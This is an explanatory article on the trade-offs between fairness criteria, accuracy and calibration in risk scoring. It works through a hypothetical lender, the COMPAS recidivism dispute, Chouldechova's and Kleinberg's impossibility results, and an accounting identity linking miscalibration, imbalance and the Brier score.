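# What fairness constraints cost in accuracy and calibration, before, during and after training

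## Scores, decisions and the places where a fairness constraint can act

Research on algorithmic fairness in machine learning examines how prediction systems treat different groups of people. Banks use such systems to estimate who will repay a loan, and courts use them to estimate which defendants will commit another crime. Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical criteria of fairness. The most common ones compare a statistic, such as the approval rate or an error rate, between groups that differ in race, sex or age. Making a system satisfy one of these criteria usually sacrifices some predictive quality. The size of the loss depends on the criterion, when the developer intervenes, and how quality is measured.

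### Scores and decisions

A score is a model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a person has the predicted outcome. A decision is the action somebody takes based on that score, such as granting or refusing a loan, or releasing or detaining a defendant.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses separate symbols for the true risk, the score and the decision rule. The true risk r(x) is the probability of the outcome among people with features x. The score s(x) approximates r(x), sometimes badly. The decision rule d(x) turns the score into an action, usually by acting only when s(x) is at least a cutoff t. A score that equals r(x) is Bayes-optimal, which means no other score built from the same features has a smaller mean squared error.

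Much of the literature uses the phrase "fair prediction", which blurs the line between predictions and decisions. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, object that a prediction harms nobody until someone acts on it. They argue that with COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, any discrimination arises when judges use the scores. The same repayment probability can also lead to different loan decisions, which depend on the interest rate and the bank's business strategy as well. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, agree that prediction and decision-making should be kept separate, partly because the developer may not know the cutoff in advance and partly because there may be no formal cutoff, as when a person simply reads the score. But they think a score can be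 judged on its own, by whether it is equally informative about each group. On either view, a lender can have an excellent score, use it to make decisions that fail a fairness criterion, and correct those decisions without changing the score.

### A lender with two groups

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. Its model predicts repayment by giving each applicant one of four scores.

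| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: repayers | Group B: applicants | Group B: repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |

A group's base rate (or prevalence) is the share of its members who have the outcome, here 60% for A and 40% for B. In the formulas below, S is the score, G is the group, Y = 1 means the applicant repays, and D = 1 means the lender grants the loan. P(… ∣ …) is the probability of what comes before the bar among the people described after it.

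### Measures of a score

Calibration within groups holds when, among people of one group with score s, a share s has the outcome:

P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

The table's score of 0.6 is calibrated within each group, since 180 of group A's 300 applicants with that score repay, as do 120 of group B's 200, which is 60% in both cases. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why calibration within groups is desirable. If a score of 0.6 meant a 70% chance of repayment in one group and 50% in the other, a lender who noticed would have a clear incentive to treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their group.

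Global calibration is weaker. It drops the group from the condition:

P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s) = s, for every score s.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) assumes only global calibration, and measures miscalibration within groups as the difference in outcome rates between people of the two groups who share a score. A score can be globally calibrated and still be miscalibrated within groups. Suppose the lender discarded the model and gave all 2,000 applicants a score of 0.5. Exactly 1,000 of them repay, so the score is globally calibrated. But 60% of group A repays and only 40% of group B does, a difference of 20 percentage points between people with the same score.

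Ordinary training often produces scores that are calibrated within groups, provided the model can detect group membership, directly or through other features. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict income from US census data. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. A developer who imposes some other criterion therefore often starts with a calibrated score and may lose some of that calibration.

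The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = E[(S − Y)²], where E stands for the average over people.

Among people with a calibrated score s, a share s repay, each with a squared error of (1 − s)², and the remaining 1 − s default, each with a squared error of s². Their average squared error is s(1 − s), which is 0.16 at scores of 0.2 and 0.8 and 0.24 at scores of 0.4 and 0.6. Half of each group scores 0.2 or 0.8 and the other half scores 0.4 or 0.6, so the Brier score is 0.200 in both groups.

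AUC, short for the area under the ROC curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀),

where S₁ is the score of a random repayer and S₀ that of a random defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The lender's model has an AUC of 0.725 within each group.

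### Measures of a decision

If an applicant has a calibrated score s, granting the loan is correct with probability s and refusing it is correct with probability 1 − s. A lender who wants to maximize correct decisions therefore lends whenever the score exceeds 0.5. In the example, this lender approves everyone with a score of 0.6 or 0.8. Of the 700 approved applicants in group A, 500 repay and 200 default; of the 300 in group B, 200 repay and 100 default.

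| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | P(D = 1) | 70% | 30% |
| Accuracy | P(D = Y) | 70% | 70% |
| True positive rate | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1) | 83.3% | 50% |
| False negative rate | P(D = 0 ∣ Y = 1) | 16.7% | 50% |
| False positive rate | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0) | 50% | 16.7% |
| Positive predictive value | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1) | 71.4% | 66.7% |

No rule that uses only these scores and group membership can exceed 70% accuracy, because the scores are calibrated within each group, so knowing a person's group does not improve the prediction. The lender also applies the same cutoff to everyone. Even so, it refuses half of the borrowers in group B who would repay, compared with one in six in group A. The gap arises because these borrowers' scores are distributed differently in the two groups. As the first table shows, most of those in A have a score of 0.8, while half of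 those in B have a score of 0.2 or 0.4.

A "positive" here is a loan, which the applicant wants. In criminal justice the predicted outcome is usually a new offence, so a positive is unfavourable and a false positive is a person wrongly predicted to reoffend. Some credit models predict default instead of repayment, so a positive counts against the applicant. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a frequent source of confusion.

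### The fairness criteria

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, holds when every group receives the positive decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 ∣ G = A) = P(D = 1 ∣ G = B).

The lender misses it by 40 percentage points.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, think this is the wrong target. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. It also rules out perfection. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, and would fail. They propose equalized odds, under which both error rates are equal across groups:

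P(D = 1 ∣ Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 ∣ Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The lender with perfect foresight passes this test because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in each group. The lender with the real model fails, with a gap of 33.3 percentage points between groups on each rate. Equal opportunity, also from Hardt and colleagues, is a relaxed version that keeps only the condition for y = 1, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

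Predictive parity holds when the positive predictive value is equal across groups:

P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G = B).

The lender misses this one as well, by almost 5 points, even though its score is perfectly calibrated within both groups. Above the cutoff, group A has more people at 0.8 than at 0.6, while group B has more at 0.6. The cutoff treats both scores the same, so the difference in mix produces the gap.

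Much of the technical literature uses "independence" for demographic parity, "separation" for equalized odds and "sufficiency" for the calibration family. Benger and Ligett write in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* that, for yes-or-no classifiers, sufficiency corresponds to calibration within subgroups. A system can satisfy a criterion in its scores but fail it in its decisions, or the reverse, so readers have to check which of the two an author is applying it to.

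### The fairness–accuracy frontier

Most developers allow some slack, which is the largest departure from exact equality that the constraint permits. For demographic parity with slack ε, no group's approval rate may fall more than ε below another's. Some authors instead require the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher, following a rule of thumb from discussions of US discrimination law. The lender's ratio is 30 to 70, or 43%, which is below that threshold.

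The fairness–accuracy frontier, or Pareto frontier, gives the highest accuracy reachable at each amount of slack:

F(ε) = the maximum of P(D = Y) over all decision rules whose violation is at most ε.

For equalized odds, we measure the violation as the larger of the two error-rate gaps. At a slack of 33.3 points or more, the lender can keep its single cutoff, so the frontier is at 70% accuracy. At zero slack, the frontier is at least 50%, because a lender who approves everybody has the same error rates in both groups and is right about the 1,000 people who repay. The value of a fairness method depends on how much of the accuracy between 50% and 70% it can preserve.

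The shape of the frontier depends on what counts as a violation. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) examines the trade-off between accuracy and gaps in error rates. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) uses the difference between two groups' mean squared errors as its disparity. It places a model on the frontier if no other model can reduce either group's error or the disparity without increasing another of these three quantities. By this measure the lender has no disparity, because its Brier score is 0.200 in both groups. The paper also notes that the frontier describes a whole population, which nobody observes. A lender with a finite sample ends up somewhat short of the frontier, and the shortfall can fall mostly on one group.

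### Three places to intervene

Preprocessing alters the training data or recodes the features into a representation that carries no information about group membership. In-processing builds the fairness criterion into training, so that the model learns to predict and to satisfy the criterion at the same time. Postprocessing leaves the finished score unchanged and changes only the decisions, for instance with a cutoff that differs by group.

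Researchers disagree about which of these stages should lose the least utility. Barocas and colleagues note that a constraint at training time can lead to the highest utility, because the developer optimizes the model with the criterion in view. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) reports an opposing argument from economics, that developers should train the model for predictive performance without any constraint and pursue social goals in a separate decision step. In practice, postprocessing works on a model that the developer cannot retrain, but it usually involves openly treating people differently by group. Preprocessing and in-processing avoid that, but Scantamburlo and colleagues think these methods work only if the decision-maker applies a rule fixed in advance, which they consider unrealistic in many cases.

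### What "cost" can mean

A claim that a method reduces performance only slightly is incomplete unless it names the performance measure. Accuracy is the usual choice, but it can mislead. A model that predicts that nobody will have a fatal traffic accident is right about nearly everyone, but useless. The Brier score, AUC and calibration within groups measure the quality of the model's scores, not of the decisions based on them. Another measure is the decision-maker's utility, which for a lender is roughly profit.

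Each of these measures can change without the others changing. Suppose the lender earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default. We can then compare its starting position with the results of four changes.

| Scores and rule | Accuracy | Brier score | AUC within each group | Calibrated within groups? | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, cutoff 0.5 | 70% | 0.200 | 0.725 | Yes | −200 |
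| Every score moved halfway to 0.5, cutoff 0.5 | 70% | 0.2125 | 0.725 | No | −200 |
| Everyone scored at the group's base rate, cutoff 0.5 | 60% | 0.240 | 0.5 | Yes | −600 |
| Original scores, cutoff 0.75 | 65% | 0.200 | 0.725 | Yes | +100 |
| Original scores, no loans at all | 50% | 0.200 | 0.725 | Yes | 0 |

Moving every score halfway to 0.5 makes the scores badly calibrated. For example, people with a new score of 0.65 repay 80% of the time. Accuracy doesn't change, because everyone stays on the same side of the cutoff, and neither does AUC, because the order of the scores is the same. Only the Brier score reflects some of the loss of calibration. Petersen and colleagues warn against reading it as a pure measure of calibration, since it also depends on how well the scores separate repayers from defaulters.

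The base-rate score has the opposite defect. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between members of the same group, so the lender approves all of group A and none of group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could deliberately do something similar by scoring applicants on their neighbourhood and ignoring their income and credit history. As long as the two groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can still turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. Calibration is worth preserving, but a method can preserve it and still distinguish poorly between individuals or exclude creditworthy applicants.

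Raising the cutoff to 0.75 makes the lender less accurate but turns its loss into a profit. A default here costs 3 times what a repaid loan earns, so a loan at score s is profitable on average only if s > 3(1 − s), that is, above 0.75. In their own credit example, Barocas and colleagues assume a default costs 6 times what a repaid loan earns. The break-even score would then be 6/7, about 0.86, and this lender would do best to make no loans.

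*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) treats the trade-off as a loss of utility, because a decision-maker who has to satisfy a fairness requirement must usually depart from the rule that best serves its own goal. The last row of the table shows an extreme case, a lender who refuses everybody and so satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds exactly. Accuracy is 20 points lower than with the single cutoff at 0.5. Profit is 200 higher than with that cutoff, but 100 lower than with the cutoff at 0.75. The Brier score, AUC and calibration don't change, because the scores are the same.

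## The COMPAS dispute and the conflict between calibration and equal error rates

The hypothetical lender had perfectly calibrated scores and very unequal error rates. In 2016, COMPAS, a real tool with roughly the same combination, set off a dispute that prompted much of the research on fairness constraints. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) was developed by Northpointe, now called equivant. It scores defendants from a questionnaire and criminal records, without asking about race. *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe analyzed the same data and denied this.

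### What ProPublica measured

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people assessed at that stage. They then searched public records up to 1 April 2016 for new arrests, matching people by name and date of birth.

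COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted medium and high scores as flags because Northpointe's practitioner guide says supervision agencies take more interest in people with those scores. The outcome was a new arrest within two years, the period COMPAS predictions are meant to cover. The final sample had 7,214 people, including 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

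| Defendants | Not flagged | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged 805 of 1,795 black defendants, a false positive rate of 44.85%, and 349 of 1,488 white defendants, a rate of 23.45%. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. COMPAS did not flag 48% of the white defendants who had a new arrest, compared with 28% of the black defendants who did.

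Some critics thought that ProPublica had set the cutoff too low. Flagging only defendants with high scores lowers the false positive rate to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but raises the ratio between the two rates from about two to about three. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found unequal error rates across the whole range of cutoffs. She also doubted that a high cutoff would suit the courts, since missing a reoffender is, by published estimates, between 2.6 and 15 or more times as bad as a false alarm.

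Differences in criminal history do not fully account for the gap either. In a ProPublica regression that held prior crimes, later arrests, age and gender constant, black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score. Chouldechova (2016), in the short first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, looked only at people charged with misdemeanours, the least serious category of crime. Black defendants had higher false positive rates than white defendants with a similar number of prior offences.

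### Northpointe's reply

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The subtitle names the two properties the company claimed for COMPAS, "accuracy equity and predictive parity". According to Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Northpointe complained that ProPublica had not reported accuracy by race, which was similar for the two groups. Northpointe also grouped people by prediction instead of outcome, and asked how many flagged people had no new arrest and how many unflagged people had one. Both sets of figures can be calculated from ProPublica's counts.

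| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of new arrests | 51% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Flagged people with no new arrest | 37% | 41% |
| Unflagged people with a new arrest | 35% | 29% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

The groups differed by 3 to 6 percentage points on Northpointe's measures and by about 20 points on ProPublica's. On Northpointe's measures, a flag was slightly more reliable for black defendants and a low score slightly more reliable for white defendants. ProPublica had itself published these predictive values, and had reported that COMPAS ranked pairs of defendants correctly about as often in each group (62.5% for white and 62.3% for black defendants). The two sides largely agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which of them would reveal bias.

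Two criminal justice academics and a court official sided with Northpointe, arguing that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it. Calibration here means that people with the same score have the same rate of new arrests whatever their race. This is weaker than the definition given earlier, because a COMPAS score of 7 is not meant as a 70% probability. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated in this weaker sense, and that it satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 and above.

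These are separate findings, because a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cutoff. The lender's score failed it by almost 5 points. The 2016 version of Chouldechova's paper treated predictive parity as a consequence of calibration. The 2017 version corrects this and bases its main result on predictive parity itself.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's finding follows almost automatically from Northpointe's when base rates differ. Take a group of n people with base rate p, which here means the share with a new arrest. In the formulas below, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The number of people with a new arrest is np. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so the number of true positives is

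TP = n × p × (1 − FNR).

A share PPV of all flagged people are true positives and the remaining 1 − PPV are false positives. The number of false positives is therefore

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate divides this number by the n(1 − p) people without a new arrest. After substitution n cancels, which leaves Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

With ProPublica's counts, the three factors for black defendants are

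1,901/1,795 × 805/1,369 × 1,369/1,901 = 805/1,795 = 44.85%,

and for white defendants they are

966/1,488 × 349/505 × 505/966 = 349/1,488 = 23.45%.

Everything but the false positive rate cancels, as it must, because the identity is bookkeeping and holds for any yes-or-no prediction. It is useful because it allows us to change one quantity and see what happens to the others. Suppose that COMPAS had worked equally well for both groups by Northpointe's standard and had also missed the same share of people with new arrests. We can keep the white base rate and give white defendants the black group's PPV and FNR:

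966/1,488 × 805/1,369 × 1,369/1,901 = 27.5%.

The false positive rate for black defendants is still 44.85%, so a gap of about 17 points remains, entirely because of the difference in base rates. The actual gap was 21 points because COMPAS also flagged a smaller share of the white defendants who went on to have a new arrest. The size of the gap caused by base rates depends on which PPV and FNR the groups share. If both had the white group's values, the false positive rate for black defendants would be 38.3%, almost 15 points above the white rate. In both cases the black rate is 1.63 times the white rate, because the black group's value of p/(1 − p) is 1.63 times the white group's.

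A developer could equalize the error rates and let the predictive values differ. If white defendants had the same error rates as black defendants, 51% of flagged white defendants would have a new arrest, compared with 63% of flagged black defendants. Judges would then have the same incentive to consider race that lenders have when scores are miscalibrated. When base rates differ, the identity allows PPV and both error rates to be equal across groups only if every flagged person goes on to have a new arrest, which was far from true of COMPAS. In that case, PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, so the false negative rates can be equal too.

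### The impossibility theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to a flag. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, independently and at about the same time. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in the full sense defined earlier.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

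The balance conditions extend equal error rates to scores. For example, the tool would violate balance for the negative class if, among defendants with no new arrest, black defendants had a higher average score than white defendants. The theorem is that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the features allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates.

The proof needs little more than an average. Let a group have base rate p, and let y be the average score of its members who have the outcome and x the average score of those who do not. If the score is calibrated, the scores in the group add up to the number of people with the outcome, so the group's average score is p. This gives

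(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) also differs, so one pair of values can satisfy both groups' equations only if 1 − y = 0. Then y = 1 and x = 0, so prediction is perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone who has the outcome and 0 for everyone who doesn't. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and there is no conflict.

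In the lender's calibrated scores, for example, repayers average 0.667 in group A and 0.5 in group B, while defaulters average 0.5 in A and 0.333 in B. Group B's repayers therefore appear as risky, on average, as group A's defaulters.

Neither exception helps a developer much. In practice, nobody can predict human behaviour perfectly. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, but a useful score may still fail to do so. The simplest score that satisfies them gives everybody the base rate, which is uninformative. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

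The proof does not depend on the source of the scores. It applies to a judge's probability estimates as well as a machine's, so replacing COMPAS with human judgment would not remove the conflict. Northpointe's statisticians had already observed that equal error rates were hard to achieve when base rates differ considerably, and Kleinberg and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of such observations. A developer can still give up calibration and satisfy both balance conditions.

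### Errors in the data

ProPublica published its data, which Barenstein calls perhaps the most widely used dataset in algorithmic fairness. He also found a serious mistake in it. ProPublica's criminal records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped the people assessed after that date who had no new arrest, but kept the 998 who had one. Keeping them raised the recidivism rate in the two-year file from 36.2% to 45.1%.

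| Statistic | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

(The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who have no new arrest.)

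The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, whom the mistake didn't affect. The false negative rates barely change, because COMPAS had flagged 62% of the 998 extra people and 63% of the others with a new arrest. Overall accuracy barely changes either. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds, but the statistics that Northpointe relied on do change. The positive predictive values are about 6 points apart in the corrected data instead of 4. Northpointe's team missed the mistake when it reanalysed the file, as did the academics and the court official who defended COMPAS.

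Correcting the file doesn't weaken Chouldechova's argument. With the corrected counts, equal PPV and FNR would force the black false positive rate to be 1.73 times the white rate, slightly more than the 1.63 above. The mistake matters more for studies of calibration, because the file's recidivism rate is too high at every COMPAS score from 1 to 10. A model trained on the uncorrected data will therefore learn to overestimate the risk of a new arrest.

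Record matching is a smaller problem. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%, often because someone had entered a name or date of birth incorrectly.

ProPublica counted a person as a recidivist if they were arrested for a new offence, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for failing to appear in court. Correcting errors in the file would still leave a record of arrests rather than crimes. Someone who commits a burglary but is not arrested counts as not having reoffended, and if COMPAS flagged that person, the data record a false positive. An innocent person who is arrested counts as a recidivist, and flagging them counts as a correct prediction. If police are more likely to arrest black people than white people for the same conduct, the measured difference in base rates is partly a difference in policing, and a score can be calibrated to arrests without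 being calibrated to crime. The theorems on calibration and error rates still hold, but only for the recorded outcome, which here is arrest.

### Which criterion matters morally

The theorems show that calibration and equal error rates generally cannot both hold, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend which to give up. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* did not settle the question either. Loi and Heitz (2022) point out in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that it offers no clear argument that unequal error rates are discriminatory.

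*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) is the best-known philosophical defence of calibration. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria and asks whether a perfectly fair algorithm could violate each one. If it could, the criterion is not necessary for fairness. In his example, each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The algorithm uses the label as the score and predicts heads whenever it exceeds 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well.

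Suppose that room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B holds 10 people at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4. The algorithm predicts heads for labels above 0.5. If the coins land in line with their labels, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The false positive rate is then 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B, and the positive predictive value is 75% in A and 60% in B. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there happen to be closer to a toss-up, and nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room. Yet the algorithm violates every one of the eleven criteria except calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal.

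Hedden also gives a direct reason to want calibration. If a score means something different in each group, people already seem to be treated differently because of their group. He doesn't claim that calibration is enough for fairness, and he allows that unequal error rates can be evidence that something else is wrong.

The example shows that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness in every conceivable case, but its bearing on COMPAS is much less clear. Room membership is random and has no effect on the coins, whereas race affects where people live, how the police treat them and what appears on their criminal records. Hedden accepts that the cases are not analogous, but replies that one counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. *People are not coins*, a response that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes, accepts this but argues that his reasoning does not carry over to most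 automated decision systems now in use, and that criteria such as equal error rates might be necessary for some of them.

Defenders of equal error rates start from what happens to people after the prediction. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives every flagged defendant a harsh penalty and everybody else a mild one. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is

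(harsh penalty − mild penalty) × (FPR of black defendants − FPR of white defendants).

If a flag meant 30 days in jail and no flag meant none, then among defendants with no new arrest, black defendants would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail and white defendants 7 days. A judge may find the flag equally informative about both groups, but that doesn't help the people in jail. As Chouldechova recognizes, this argument depends on how the score is used. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who receives help, and a false positive may then benefit the person flagged.

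Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar whose work Hedden discusses, looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's data, this ratio is 1.6 for black defendants and about 0.5 for white defendants. With this cutoff, COMPAS thus leans towards overestimating risk for black defendants and underestimating it for white defendants, which might mean that somebody cares less about wrongly punishing black people. Hellman treats such a difference as a possible sign of unfairness, not proof. That caution is warranted, since the ratio also differs between the two rooms in Hedden's example, where it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B.

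Calibration has its critics too. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, we do not think a lack of calibration makes a process unfairly biased, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Sharad Goel, in a talk abstract reproduced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, rejects both calibration and equal error rates as definitions of fairness. He argues that equal error rates can harm the groups they are supposed to protect, and that calibration gives little guarantee of equitable decisions. He would often prefer to treat people of similar risk similarly.

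Loi and Heitz think that whether a lack of calibration between groups is discriminatory depends on the case. They use Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination, under which a practice usually has to make members of a socially salient group worse off than others. In their first example, a recommendation system's scores are not calibrated between groups. People in one group can expect worse results from relying on it, so the lack of calibration discriminates against them. In their second example, a decision-maker uses scores that also lack calibration, but the error rates are equal and neither group is worse off. They argue that nobody is discriminated against in this case. If they are right, an example in which calibration or equal error rates matter does not show that they matter for bail.

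In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker criterion than calibration, called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. A developer who adopted it would keep some of calibration's properties but lose the guarantee that a score means the same probability in each group.

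Hedden argues that an algorithm can be fair even if the decisions based on it, or the society around it, are unjust, so the moral dispute need not be about the score. A county that objected to the effects of COMPAS could keep the predictions and set different cutoffs for different groups, or change the conditions that lead to different arrest rates. With calibrated scores, equalizing the error rates would generally require different cutoffs. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that separate cutoffs would mean detaining some people while releasing others who are just as likely to reoffend, whereas a single cutoff on a calibrated score holds everyone to the same standard of risk.

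## How much miscalibration a smaller error gap requires

The impossibility theorems show that COMPAS could not have met both Northpointe's and ProPublica's fairness criteria. They provide little information about how much of one criterion a developer must give up to get closer to the other. Elzayn and Goldin give an equation relating the sizes of the two criteria's violations to each other and to the Brier score.

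### The accounting identity

Let G be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. At each score s, miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates:

m(s) = P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G = 1) − P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G = 0).

For each outcome y, imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores:

i(y) = E[S ∣ Y = y, G = 1] − E[S ∣ Y = y, G = 0].

A score that satisfies both of Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions has i(1) = i(0) = 0. Elzayn and Goldin combine the m(s) into a weighted sum M, and the two i(y) into a weighted sum I. The weight of a score or outcome is the share of all people who have it, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of those people who belong to group A. A score that only one group receives has a weight of zero, since the other group has nobody with that score to compare them with.

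With these weights, each sum is an average covariance. Among people with the same score s, the covariance of Y and G is p(1 − p) × m(s), so M = E[Cov(Y, G ∣ S)]. Likewise, I = E[Cov(S, G ∣ Y)]. The proof uses the law of total covariance, which splits a covariance into the average covariance within subgroups and the covariance of the subgroups' averages.

1. Split Cov(Y, G) by score. The part within scores is M. Under global calibration the average outcome at score s is s, so the part between scores is Cov(S, G). This gives Cov(Y, G) = M + Cov(S, G).
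2. Split Cov(S, G) by outcome. This gives Cov(S, G) = I + Cov(E[S ∣ Y], E[G ∣ Y]).
3. Combine the two: M + I = Cov(Y, G) − Cov(E[S ∣ Y], E[G ∣ Y]).
4. Let Q = P(G = 1 ∣ Y = 1) − P(G = 1 ∣ Y = 0), the difference in group A's share between people with the outcome and people without it. Because Y has only two values, Cov(Y, G) = Var(Y) × Q. For a globally calibrated score, the other covariance is Var(S) × Q.
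5. The Brier score of a globally calibrated score is Var(Y) − Var(S). Therefore

M + I = Brier score × Q.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". The impossibility theorem follows immediately. If a score is calibrated within groups and satisfies both balance conditions, M and I are zero, so either the Brier score is zero (perfect prediction) or Q is zero (equal base rates).

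### The exchange rate for the lender

Group A accounts for 600 of the hypothetical lender's 1,000 repayers and 400 of its 1,000 defaulters, so Q is 0.2. For any globally calibrated score, the total is then one fifth of the Brier score.

| Scores | Brier score | Total | Imbalance I | Miscalibration M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 0.5 for a random half of each group, original scores for the rest | 0.225 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
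| 0.5 for everyone | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Everyone scored at the group's base rate | 0.240 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 |

Giving more and more people a score of 0.5 moves the lender from the first row to the third, and each 0.01 reduction in imbalance adds 0.0125 to miscalibration. This method is inefficient, and a better one might add closer to 0.01. No score built from the same information can have a Brier score below 0.2, so imbalance and miscalibration must total at least 0.04. A lender who eliminates the imbalance therefore has to accept miscalibration of at least 0.04.

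A lower Brier score shrinks the total violation, so Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. They accept that accuracy can conflict with a particular criterion, and a lower Brier score often doesn't shrink the specific violation somebody cares about. For example, replacing a score of 0.5 for everyone with the original scores makes the lender's predictions much better but raises the imbalance from 0 to 0.04.

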